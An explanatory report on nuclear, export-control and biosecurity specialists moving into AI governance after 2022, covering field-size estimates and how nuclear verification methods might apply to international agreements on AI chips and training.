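# The movement of arms control and biosecurity specialists into AI governance

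## Which fields are involved, and why did AI governance turn to them after 2022?

Since 2022, specialists in nuclear verification, nonproliferation, export controls and biosecurity have taken up work on artificial intelligence (AI) in companies, think tanks, universities and governments. They have joined the field of AI governance, which comprises the rules, institutions and policy work meant to steer how people build and use AI, including work inside the companies that build it. Their original fields all deal, wholly or partly, with weapons of mass destruction, which officials usually group as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). A specialist may work in two or three of these fields over a career, but the daily work differs a good deal between them, as does the expertise each offers to people who worry about AI.

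### The four source fields

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, through declarations, inspections, sensors or intelligence. Its largest standing example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose staff confirm that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, Xinhua reported in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The typical job is safeguards inspector. At a power plant, the inspector views the cooling pond through a device that detects the blue glow of spent fuel, and compares what is there with what the operator declared. A full inventory of a large facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two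 weeks. About ten years ago the IAEA employed around 385 inspectors, mostly physicists, chemists and engineers. It hired 15 to 25 a year from some 250 applicants and trained them for five or six months before their first facility visit. New inspectors learn to measure material and audit a plant's accounts. They also learn to look for signs of undeclared material, the trainer Therese Renis explained in an IAEA account. Undeclared material is the harder problem. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use in 75 states that had granted it extra access. In 61 others with the same access, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

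Nonproliferation, the work of stopping more states or groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, is a looser field with no single main employer. Craig and Ruzicka (2012), in *Who's in, who's out?*, count academic programmes, think tanks, campaigning groups, charitable foundations and government departments among its members. Outside government, a typical job is policy analyst at a think tank. According to *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an overview of the nuclear field by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, foundations pay such people to do policy research, graduate teaching, some advocacy, and "track II diplomacy", in which analysts meet current and former officials, often from different states, without formally negotiating. Analysts need to know the treaties and enough about the technology to tell a civilian programme from a military one. They also need patience, contacts, and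 a sense of what wording two hostile governments could both accept.

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge may go to foreign buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers many of them, and the typical job is licensing officer. The officer reviews applications to determine whether the item meets a technical threshold on the control list, who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do with it. Other staff carry out end-use checks abroad to confirm that buyers are genuine. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) what happens when a foreign government prevents a check. After 60 days without one, the bureau puts the buyer on its Unverified List, and a further 60-day process can end with the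 buyer on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The work requires some engineering, some law and close scrutiny of company names. Setting the technical thresholds is harder still. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the bureau under President Biden, described it to The Wire China as "a fraught process", in which the information kept changing and the rules had to change with it.

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, especially deliberate or accidental ones. Its specialists work in health ministries, laboratories, defence agencies and policy institutes, and many trained as microbiologists or epidemiologists. Some screen orders at companies that make DNA for customers. They compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins, find out who the customer is, and decide whether a match is a harmless sequence shared with other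 organisms or a reason to refuse. This takes a biologist's judgement about what a fragment could do and an interest in buyers similar to a licensing officer's. Laboratories grade their precautions by biosafety level, with stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. A small part of the field, worst-case biosecurity, deals only with outbreaks that could kill a large share of humanity.

### What drew AI governance to these fields

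The turn to these fields began with controls on hardware. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, arguing among other things that China used these capabilities to produce weapons of mass destruction. The rules turned a question about AI into one of licensing, which required setting thresholds and checking buyers. The Wire China traces much of the thinking behind them to analysts outside the bureau, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at a commission on AI that Congress had set up. Several of them had joined the Biden administration by 2021, where they took the existing statutes and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go", in the words of a former Commerce Department official. AI policy people were therefore already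 using export controls some months before the idea of an AI agency on the nuclear model drew wide public attention.

That attention came suddenly the following spring. On 22 May, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. This authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment once a project passed a threshold of capability or computing power. They thought tracking computing and energy use might make the idea workable, and they cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies of the same kind. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).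 The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology.

On 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the world to heed the experts who ranked AI with nuclear war as a threat (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies* (Lederer, 2023) reports that he looked favourably on a UN agency for AI modelled on the IAEA at the same press conference. He also complained that governments and international organisations had for decades invested too little in staff with scientific and technical knowledge, which made his the only one of the spring's three calls to mention staffing.

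Nuclear specialists and those in related fields then had to decide how seriously to take the comparison. By September 2023, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore was drawing lessons from the IAEA's practice of sharing information and training people. The fellow acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) that criminals can use AI in any ordinary office, while a nuclear power plant is hard to hide. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, later explicitly called on nuclear policy experts to apply their understanding of escalation and norm-building between rivals to AI. Jones accepted that AI escapes state control more easily and lacks reliable verification tools, but saw this as a reason for nuclear experts to lead. It remains disputed whether these differences are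 instead a reason to doubt that their methods transfer to AI.

The companies' own safety frameworks created a more concrete demand. Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, with AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. The policy required stricter security and testing for models that could do more catastrophic harm. The announcement's example of misuse was terrorists or states building biological weapons. A revision that took effect in October 2024 explicitly extended the concern to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

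OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 and included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from the start. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed release only if the rating was medium or below after safeguards. A model rated medium for CBRN if it meaningfully helped existing experts make a known threat. It rated high if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A release decision could therefore depend on how much the same advice would help an expert or a student, which a software engineer has no particular training to judge. OpenAI evidently recognized this, since one of its reasons for treating the risks separately was that it could use "domain-specific talent" to build the tests.

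Governments set up their own testing bodies in the same months. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced the first on 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, along with partnerships with a US counterpart and with Singapore. The institute's remit ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of human control, but its work on misuse concentrated on chemical and biological capabilities, where weapons specialists already had expertise, and on offensive cyber capabilities. The institute later counted ten such bodies worldwide and pointed to a text in which governments had singled out chemical and biological weapons capabilities as a danger that AI developers must address. In early 2025 the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026)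 explains as a sign of a broader mandate covering both safety and security.

Demand for this expertise did not rise everywhere. In 2025 the second Trump administration allowed some AI chip sales to China that it had earlier banned, in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. So many specialists were leaving the Commerce Department that its work on chip exports slowed, and the National Security Council had also lost much of its technical knowledge. A former official, speaking about AI and chips, told The Wire China, "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." The comparison shows how far people in Washington had come to see AI policy as related to weapons control.

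### An earlier change of subject

Nuclear specialists have changed their subject before. In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, a blog post for the Pacific Forum research institute, Spencer Gross describes the years after the Soviet collapse, when security debates no longer revolved around nuclear weapons. Arms control scholars had built their careers on the arsenals of two superpowers, and some of them recast their expertise around nonproliferation, the more urgent-seeming task of keeping nuclear weapons from new states and terrorists. By Gross's account, they kept their funding and relevance through the 1990s and 2000s while the broader field shrank. He argues that expert communities survive by tying their knowledge to a problem decision-makers already worry about, rather than waiting to be rediscovered.

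Gross gives no source for this history and offers it as advice to a worried profession, so it warrants some caution. The scholarly literature supports part of it. Craig and Ruzicka, who study international politics at Aberystwyth University, describe a "nonproliferation complex" that stretches from the IAEA to research centres such as the Monterey Institute, with so many organisations that new umbrella networks have formed to connect them. In 2012 they called it a multibillion-pound industry. That fits the claim that nonproliferation offered money and influence after the Cold War. It fits less well with a picture of a few adaptable scholars in a dwindling profession, although an industry that includes government departments can prosper while university arms control does not.

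The scholars who took up nonproliferation in the 1990s were moving into an established field. Nonproliferation had been a formal aim of international policy since states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it already had an inspectorate and a literature. In January 2004, Kennette Benedict of the MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, wrote that terrorism and a more forceful American foreign policy had prompted further rethinking among both the arms control community and its donors. Benedict was writing as events unfolded and from the funders' side, so her account is better evidence that money and specialists tend to shift together than a recollection two decades later would be.

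The precedent has an obvious weakness as a guide to the present. An arms control scholar who took up nonproliferation in 1993 still worked on nuclear weapons, and the nuclear field could still use what that scholar learned. A former inspector who designs checks on data centres has left the nuclear field, at least for now. Gross instead advises nuclear specialists to work with AI safety researchers, climate scientists and health experts where their risks meet, such as AI in nuclear command and control, without giving up their core concerns. Whether specialists leave matters now because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Gross warns that such treaties had trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats whose skills have "no obvious peacetime substitute".

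People who want an AI equivalent of the IAEA think it could use these specialists' skills. However, a call for inspections is only a reason to consult an inspector, and a CBRN threshold in a company document is only a reason to hire someone who understands it. It is unclear whether AI governance needed to hire these specialists, or whether computer scientists, lawyers and generalists could have learned enough from the older fields. It is also unclear whether nuclear policy, export control and biosecurity suffered because specialists left for AI, or whether lost funding, lapsed treaties and government cuts had already done the damage.

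## How many people moved, and how could anyone tell?

Nobody knows how many specialists have moved. No government, funder or professional body appears to have counted them, and published estimates give the size of each field but not where people worked before. "Moving into AI" can also mean several different things, so even an accurate count would mislead if it combined them.

### What counts as a move

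The simplest case is a full change of job. If a safeguards inspector resigns from the IAEA, joins an AI company and stops working on nuclear material, the nuclear field loses one full-time equivalent (FTE), meaning one person's full working time or several part-time shares that add up to it. A secondment is usually a smaller loss. The employer lends someone out for a fixed period and expects them back, perhaps with useful knowledge of AI, though some people never return.

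An analyst can also take on AI without changing jobs. If a nuclear policy analyst at a think tank spends two days a week on AI, her field loses 0.4 of a full-time position, but the think tank's staff page doesn't change. The loss is smaller if she works on AI in nuclear command and control, which her field needs someone to study anyway. Arrangements like this may be common in biosecurity. CGSR, the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote in a workshop summary (2026) that the convergence of AI and biology had been a "boutique issue" only two years before. Many of the people now working on it presumably took it up without changing employer.

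Others change employer but do much the same work. A biologist who used to screen DNA orders might now test whether a chatbot will help someone evade that screening. Whether she has left biosecurity depends on how the field is defined. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he counted guardrails on AI models as part of his programme's prevention work, so by his definition the biologist may still work in biosecurity.

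The nuclear policy field can lose people without anyone changing jobs, because some graduates who would once have applied to a nuclear policy institute now apply to an AI one. Staff lists and resignation letters don't record this loss.

### Pull, push, diversion and drain

Specialists leave for different reasons, and anyone who blames AI for their old field's troubles has to separate those reasons. One is pull, where someone gives up a secure post because AI work pays better, seems more urgent or is more interesting. Good evidence of pull would be a resignation from a post that was still funded, followed by an advertisement for a replacement.

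Push means that the specialist lost the old job first, or could see the grant running out, and took AI work because it was available. The dates are the most important evidence of push. A redundancy notice in March and an AI contract in June indicate it, even if the person later describes the change as a calling. CGSR notes that the United States had stood down various national biosecurity institutions by 2026, so a researcher who found one of their former staff at an AI company would need to know whether the person moved before or after the institution was stood down.

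Diversion occurs when people starting their careers choose AI instead of the older field. It would show up in first jobs. If a master's programme in nonproliferation sent fewer graduates into nuclear posts each year and more into AI, while the number of nuclear vacancies held steady, diversion would be the likely explanation. If vacancies had fallen too, the figures would be weak evidence of diversion, because graduates may have gone into AI for lack of nuclear jobs.

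One funding decision can cause both push and diversion. In his Pacific Forum post, Gross writes that careers in nuclear policy narrowed as governments and philanthropists shifted money to pandemics, AI and climate, and that younger people now find it harder to enter the field or stay. An analyst who moves to AI after losing a grant is a case of push, while a student who sees this happen and chooses AI is a case of diversion. If a survey asked both why they chose AI, they might well give the same answer.

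A field suffers drain when it loses more people than it gains and its own work goes undone as a result, whatever people's motives for leaving. To establish this, one would have to compare departures with arrivals and then find the unfilled posts, late inspections or abandoned projects. A field can steadily lose people to AI without drain if replacements arrive. It can also run short of people for reasons unrelated to AI. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026), for example, reports that American government agencies and private companies are losing significant numbers of nuclear specialists to retirement while struggling to recruit and keep others.

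### How large the fields are

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is probably the most detailed public count for AI governance. McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, estimated the number of full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) at each, and separated technical research from policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese estimated that there were about 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025, compared with about 100 in an earlier estimate for 2022. The estimates drew on staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, but McAleese called the final figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess". The totals are also inconsistent, with 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in the text but 45 organisations and 489 FTEs in the table below it.

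The fivefold rise looks too steep, which matters more than that small mismatch. McAleese also estimates that the non-technical field grew by about 30% a year, and at that rate 500 people in 2025 would have been about 230 in 2022. The table also suggests a smaller rise. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 195 of the 489 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office, and the other 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those older organisations have surely grown since, but part of the apparent growth must come from a longer list of organisations. McAleese gave this explanation when a commenter noticed that the new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones. The real increase was probably between 200 and 400 people.

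A separate estimate from the start of the period is compatible with the higher baseline. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* (2023) put the total at around 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About a quarter worked on strategy, governance research or advocacy, or about 100 people, with a range of 50 to 250 across the interval. Another 800 or so worked in complementary roles, a figure 80,000 Hours called highly uncertain.

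Several readers thought McAleese's 2025 count was too low. One reasoned that if each revision finds people who had already been in the field for years, the current figure probably misses people too, and suggested an undercount of 50 to 100%. That comment was about technical researchers, but the governance table also has gaps. It has no entry for policy staff at Anthropic or for the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose long history in nuclear strategy makes it a likely employer of people from arms control. The table may also overcount in places. It lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge with 25 FTEs, but the centre also covers ethics and the humanities, and a researcher there put the relevant share at perhaps a quarter. McAleese also found that the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" had risen from 45 to over 300 since 2022. However, scholars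 choose their own tags, and an arms control professor with only one paper on AI can add this one.

Counts of people working on worst-case biosecurity are smaller and rest on fewer people's knowledge. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "basically fewer than 100 people" worked full-time on strategies that would cover such cases. In 2026 a member of his team counted about 160. That tally left out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job and people whose work helps only indirectly, but it included everyone at organisations squarely focused on the problem, even staff who care more about ordinary outbreaks. Including everyone at these organisations may explain much of the gap between the two figures, so they are poor evidence that the field grew by 60% in a year. Notices recruiting for biosecurity fellowships and projects have since repeated the figure of 160, but they take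 it from the same tally. Both figures come from a funder that was trying to attract recruits at the time and had some reason to stress how few people worked in the field.

Any estimate of the share of biosecurity specialists who moved to AI depends heavily on how broadly the field is defined. In its career guide *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, 80,000 Hours says the world already dedicates "many thousands of people" to the danger of pandemics in general. A claim that biosecurity lost a twentieth of its people to AI could be true if the field is defined narrowly but absurd if it includes everyone who works on pandemics.

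There is no headcount of the nuclear policy field. The closest substitute is the Ploughshares Fund's *Evolving the Field* (2022), a survey from December 2021 that received 158 responses. About a third of respondents worked at think tanks and another third at advocacy or grassroots groups; 86% were in the United States, and nearly half held executive or senior posts. The fund says the sample does not represent the field and gives no total for the field. Two-thirds of respondents saw dwindling funding as the most critical challenge, about ten months before the American chip controls and almost a year before ChatGPT.

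Other sources give a rough idea of the field's size. Gender Champions in Nuclear Policy's *Tested by Crisis* (2021) describes a network of leaders from 70 organisations that work on nuclear policy, but the network includes only organisations whose heads chose to join. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says that the first funding round of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications. Some applicants may have applied twice and others may work mainly on something else, but with that many applications, the field is unlikely to have fewer than several hundred people. The trend is a little clearer than the size. N Square's *After Eight*, a retrospective by an initiative that five large American funders started in the 2010s, says that the nonproliferation and disarmament community was already "small, siloed, and shrinking" when the initiative began.

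The Stimson Center uses a much broader definition, which includes military, civilian and contractor staff in the US nuclear weapons complex as well as power plant guards. Few of these people are candidates for AI policy jobs. No comparable estimate appears to exist for export control, although a personnel office could produce one, since most licensing officers are on government payrolls.

### What ten departures would do

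The fields differ so much in size that the same group of people can be a serious loss to one and a modest gain to the other. Ten people make up about 6% of a field of 160 and 2% of a field of 500. Either field-size estimate could easily be wrong by half, so the range matters as much as the central figure.

| Ten people as a share of | If the estimate is twice the true number | If the estimate is right | If the true number is half as large again |
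|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case biosecurity (160) | 12.5% of 80 | 6.3% of 160 | 4.2% of 240 |
| AI governance (500) | 4% of 250 | 2% of 500 | 1.3% of 750 |

On the central figures, each departure shrinks worst-case biosecurity by about three times as much, in percentage terms, as it enlarges AI governance. If biosecurity has only 80 people and AI governance has 750, the ratio is more than nine. If the errors run the other way, and biosecurity has 240 people and AI governance 250, the ratio is almost exactly one. People in biosecurity are therefore likely to notice the loss more than people in AI governance notice the gain, but the counts are too poor to estimate how much more.

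The 500 governance FTEs may also be the wrong total to compare many biologists against. Some test models for dangerous biological knowledge at the UK's AI Security Institute, which McAleese classes as technical work. The institute appears in both tables, with 50 technical FTEs and 25 in governance. Ten biologists are less than 1% of the 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's two groups combined.

Worst-case biosecurity is also too small to have supplied much of the growth in AI governance. Suppose AI governance took on 400 people between 2022 and 2025, the highest plausible figure from McAleese's counts. If one in ten had come from worst-case biosecurity, that field would have lost 40 people, equal to a quarter of its present size, and a loss that large would be hard to miss. Most of the new staff must have come from other fields, such as law, computer science and general policy work, or straight from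 university.

The percentage of specialists who leave is an incomplete measure of the loss, because people are not interchangeable. Only about ten people work full-time on preventing mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Losing one of them removes a tenth of the full-time workforce, and the field may also lose a project if its director leaves. Large institutions that recruit regularly can absorb more departures. A decade ago, ten extra resignations would have removed under 3% of the IAEA's inspectors, and replacing them would have taken five to eight months of hiring at its normal rate, plus training time. Whether that amounted to a drain would depend on which inspectors left and whether inspections fell behind in the meantime.

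People also move the other way. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he chose biosecurity while working at an Oxford institute where nearly everyone else was focused on AI, and his programme funds scholarships and fellowships for people who want to make a similar change. Counting only departures would overstate the net loss.

### Records of earlier careers

A survey of AI governance staff about their previous jobs would answer much of this directly. There appears to be no such survey of those who work on catastrophic risk, and the fellowships that train many of them do not seem to publish fellows' earlier careers in a form anyone could tally.

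The closest substitute, *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), covers a different population. It draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, mostly about how organisations manage their own use of AI. Privacy teams held the main responsibility in 22% of cases, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and IT in 17%, followed by data governance, ethics and security teams. Case studies of seven companies suggested that newer programmes often hire managers from a related digital field such as privacy. Neither arms control nor biosecurity is among the leading functions listed. This is weak evidence about earlier careers, because the survey recorded which team was responsible, so a former weapons inspector in a compliance department would count as compliance. The survey's sponsor is the main professional association for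 privacy specialists, which probably tilts the sample towards them. Still, the report suggests that specialists in weapons of mass destruction are rare in ordinary companies, which employ far more people under the name of AI governance than think tanks do.

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, has used a better method to study the AI development workforce. It trained a classifier to identify AI development jobs in American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people held such jobs. These profiles usually list previous employers, so the same method could also show where people worked before. Applying it to AI governance would require more manual checking, because a "policy adviser" might work on export licences or school software.

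Settling the question would require tracing careers both backwards and forwards. To trace them backwards, researchers would list everyone working in AI governance on a fixed date, starting with McAleese's list and adding the organisations it lacks, and record what each person did five years earlier. They would need a rule for who counts as a specialist, such as two years of paid work in one of the older fields, so that a single university course on arms control did not qualify. This would give the share of AI governance staff who came from each field, but would not show what those fields lost.

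To count the moves, researchers would start from archived staff pages of nuclear, export control and biosecurity organisations at the end of 2021 and find out where each person works now. The biosecurity part is manageable. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risk, carries news from sixteen organisations, and most of their staff pages would take an afternoon each to check. The researchers should record every destination, including retirement, consulting and unemployment, to show how AI compares with the rest. If 8% of a field went to AI and 20% went elsewhere, AI would account for a minority of the departures.

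Staff pages would still miss some of the most important cases. Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, appear both in that newsletter and in McAleese's governance table, so someone at either could move from biosecurity to AI without changing employer. Government licensing officers and people with classified careers may not appear on any public page. A short questionnaire would have to cover these gaps by asking how each person divides the working week, whether the old post still had funding when they left, whether anyone filled it afterwards, and what job they would have taken if the AI post had not existed. Measuring diversion would require a separate sample of people who graduated from the same nonproliferation and biosecurity courses before and after 2022, and a comparison of their first jobs with the number of entry-level vacancies each year.

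## Who moved from nuclear arms control, and does their knowledge of verification carry over to AI?

There is no count to rely on, so the best evidence comes from a small number of programmes and careers that institutions describe on their own websites. In most of these, nuclear specialists have taken up AI while continuing to work on nuclear questions. A few specialists now study how governments could verify agreements about AI itself.

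### Nuclear institutions that took up AI

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank founded by atomic bomb scientists in 1945, took up AI with outside funding. In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, gave FAS $1.5 million for an 18-month project. *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (FAS, 2024) lists plans for workshops, fellows and research on AI's implications for nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cyber security. The grant let an AI organisation influence what nuclear specialists worked on without hiring them.

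The first workshop, in February 2025, dealt with AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to forces. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote in its summary, *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), that few topics are so poorly understood "outside of very narrow communities". An analyst who takes up this question has a new topic but stays in the nuclear field. When the project ended in May, FAS (2026) listed its six workshop reports. Judging by their titles, five concern AI's effect on an existing area of security, and the sixth concerns artificial general intelligence.

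The Asilomar meeting of April 2026 had a similar balance. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research institute in Monterey, California, organised it at the conference grounds where biologists debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. More than 100 people came from AI companies, American national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities, according to the institute's own account, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The institute's programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), has sessions on whether AI lowers the barriers to nuclear and biological weapons, how it might affect escalation in a crisis, and how it could help detect proliferation. None of the five plenary sessions was mainly about checking what AI developers do.

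The organisers published seven principles two months later. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) call for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and for AI tools that monitor nuclear activity to meet existing standards of evidence. They also want AI developers to assess emerging capabilities before releasing them. This is the closest the principles come to a rule on AI development, but they include no way to check whether a developer has complied.

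The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, has a working group on AI. The university's page *International AI Governance* lists the group's three research areas: AI's effect on international security, including the risk of nuclear war; lessons from nuclear governance for AI; and uses of AI in disarmament. Only the second applies nuclear knowledge to AI. The group's leader, Sophia Hatz, has a background in peace and conflict research, according to the university. Two of its three advisers, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Robert Trager of Oxford, come from AI governance, so expertise is moving into the nuclear centre as well as out of it.

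In April 2026 the centre held a two-day online research sprint on arms control and AI governance, in which small teams analysed its data on past treaties. The call for applications, Uppsala University's *Research Sprint* (2026), invited students, researchers and practitioners and offered them contact with "AMC [the centre] and AI safety communities". About 60 people took part, and Uppsala University's *AMC Data* reports more than 20 teams. Two days of work is hardly a change of field, but it could be a graduate student's first step towards an AI job. It is too soon to know how many participants will take such a job.

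### Four careers

Rebecca Hersman has made the most senior of the documented moves. Until January 2025 she directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction, with more than 2,200 personnel and over $2.4 billion in programmes. She is now a senior research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. She left the Pentagon when the presidency changed hands, so her move is weak evidence that AI work drew her out of a nuclear post. She also still works on nuclear issues. GovAI's *Rebecca Hersman* lists consulting on nuclear risks, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rebecca Hersman* places her on the executive committee of a project on AI in nuclear command.

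Christina Krawec is closer to the popular idea of an inspector turned AI researcher, although she had a desk job at the IAEA. As a junior officer in the safeguards department, she worked on information from open sources such as news reports and scientific papers. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's interview *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*, she said she had found the post on a laboratory's jobs page after working for King's College London and interning at Lawrence Livermore. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Christina Krawec* also lists the Defense Department and Google as former employers, and describes her current consultancy as covering both safeguards and AI policy. She wrote her study of IAEA tools and AI on a fellowship from ERA, which supports AI research. She does not seem to have moved directly from the IAEA to AI, since she held other jobs as well, and she was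 still giving talks on safeguards in June 2025.

Sanaa Alvira, a former fellow in the same IAEA department, co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report on how states could check agreements about AI. Alvira still works in the nuclear field, as a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), according to *Sanaa Alvira* (India's World).

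Sarah Case Lackner moved to the same Vienna institute in September 2023 from a senior nuclear security post at the IAEA, as VCDNP's *Dr. Sarah Case Lackner* records. She spoke at Asilomar, and in January 2026 VCDNP published her report with Mara Zarka on AI and internet-connected devices in nuclear security. She took on AI as a topic while continuing to work on protecting nuclear material, so it would be a mistake to count her as a nuclear official who left for AI.

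None of the four clearly resigned from a funded nuclear post to work full time on AI verification. Others may have done so, especially people without a public biography. Richard Johnson, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, spoke for OpenAI at Asilomar, but AI companies mostly want weapons specialists for work other than verification, such as judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

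### From declared material to declared chips

Whether these specialists can help with AI governance depends on how much nuclear verification resembles the verification proposed for AI. Discussions of this question usually start with Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker believed that nobody had yet examined the comparison closely. He considered one kind of AI activity, training large models on thousands of specialised chips, because it needs physical equipment that inspectors could find.

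Nuclear verification starts when a state that has renounced nuclear weapons declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. For each facility, the operator lists the type, quantity, physical form and location of the material, so that an inspector can check whether the list is accurate.

The AI counterpart would be an inventory of chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes a confidential "hardware inventory report" listing the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. Scher and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) to build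 the inventory by tracking chips from the factory. They start there because few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to find and several small ones can share a large training run. Their plan would fail if smugglers could move chips unnoticed, a problem that export control officials already face.

The IAEA then checks the declaration by material accounting, which works like stocktaking. The opening stock, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal the stock that inspectors find at the end of the period. In a plant that handles material in bulk, the figures never match exactly, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to decide whether the gap is too large to be measurement error and whether enough material for a weapon could be missing. For plutonium, the IAEA sets that amount at eight kilograms.

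Chips are easier to count than powders and liquids, but a complete count shows only where the chips are. A chip that ran a translation service last month may be training a banned model today without having moved. Scher and Thiergart therefore discuss "compute accounting", in which a data centre records how it used its chips and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation to have taken place.

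Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In 30 days they can supply 7.2 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). If inspectors can confirm the purpose of 6.8 million, 400,000 remain unexplained. That would be acceptable if a banned training run needed 2 million. However, five data centres with the same gap would together have enough unexplained chip-hours for the run, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Past computation would also be harder to check than uranium, which inspectors can weigh again months later. For computation, they depend on whatever records or measurements someone made at the time.

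### Inspecting the building and checking the work

At nuclear sites, inspectors measure material, compare the plant's layout with its declared design, and use cameras and seals to monitor the plant between visits. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

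Some knowledge of nuclear verification could carry over to AI almost unchanged. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Much of this work would be familiar to someone who has verified an inventory at a nuclear fuel plant. A more technical method would verify a chip's approximate location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, each reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

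To find out what the chips are doing, the inspector would need methods for which nuclear practice offers little guidance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three use hardware:

- Security features built into the chips could record traces of their work for confidential analysis.
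- Network taps, devices that both sides had examined beforehand, could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use.
- Sensors could measure signs such as power consumption, while a separate, trusted set of computers repeated samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

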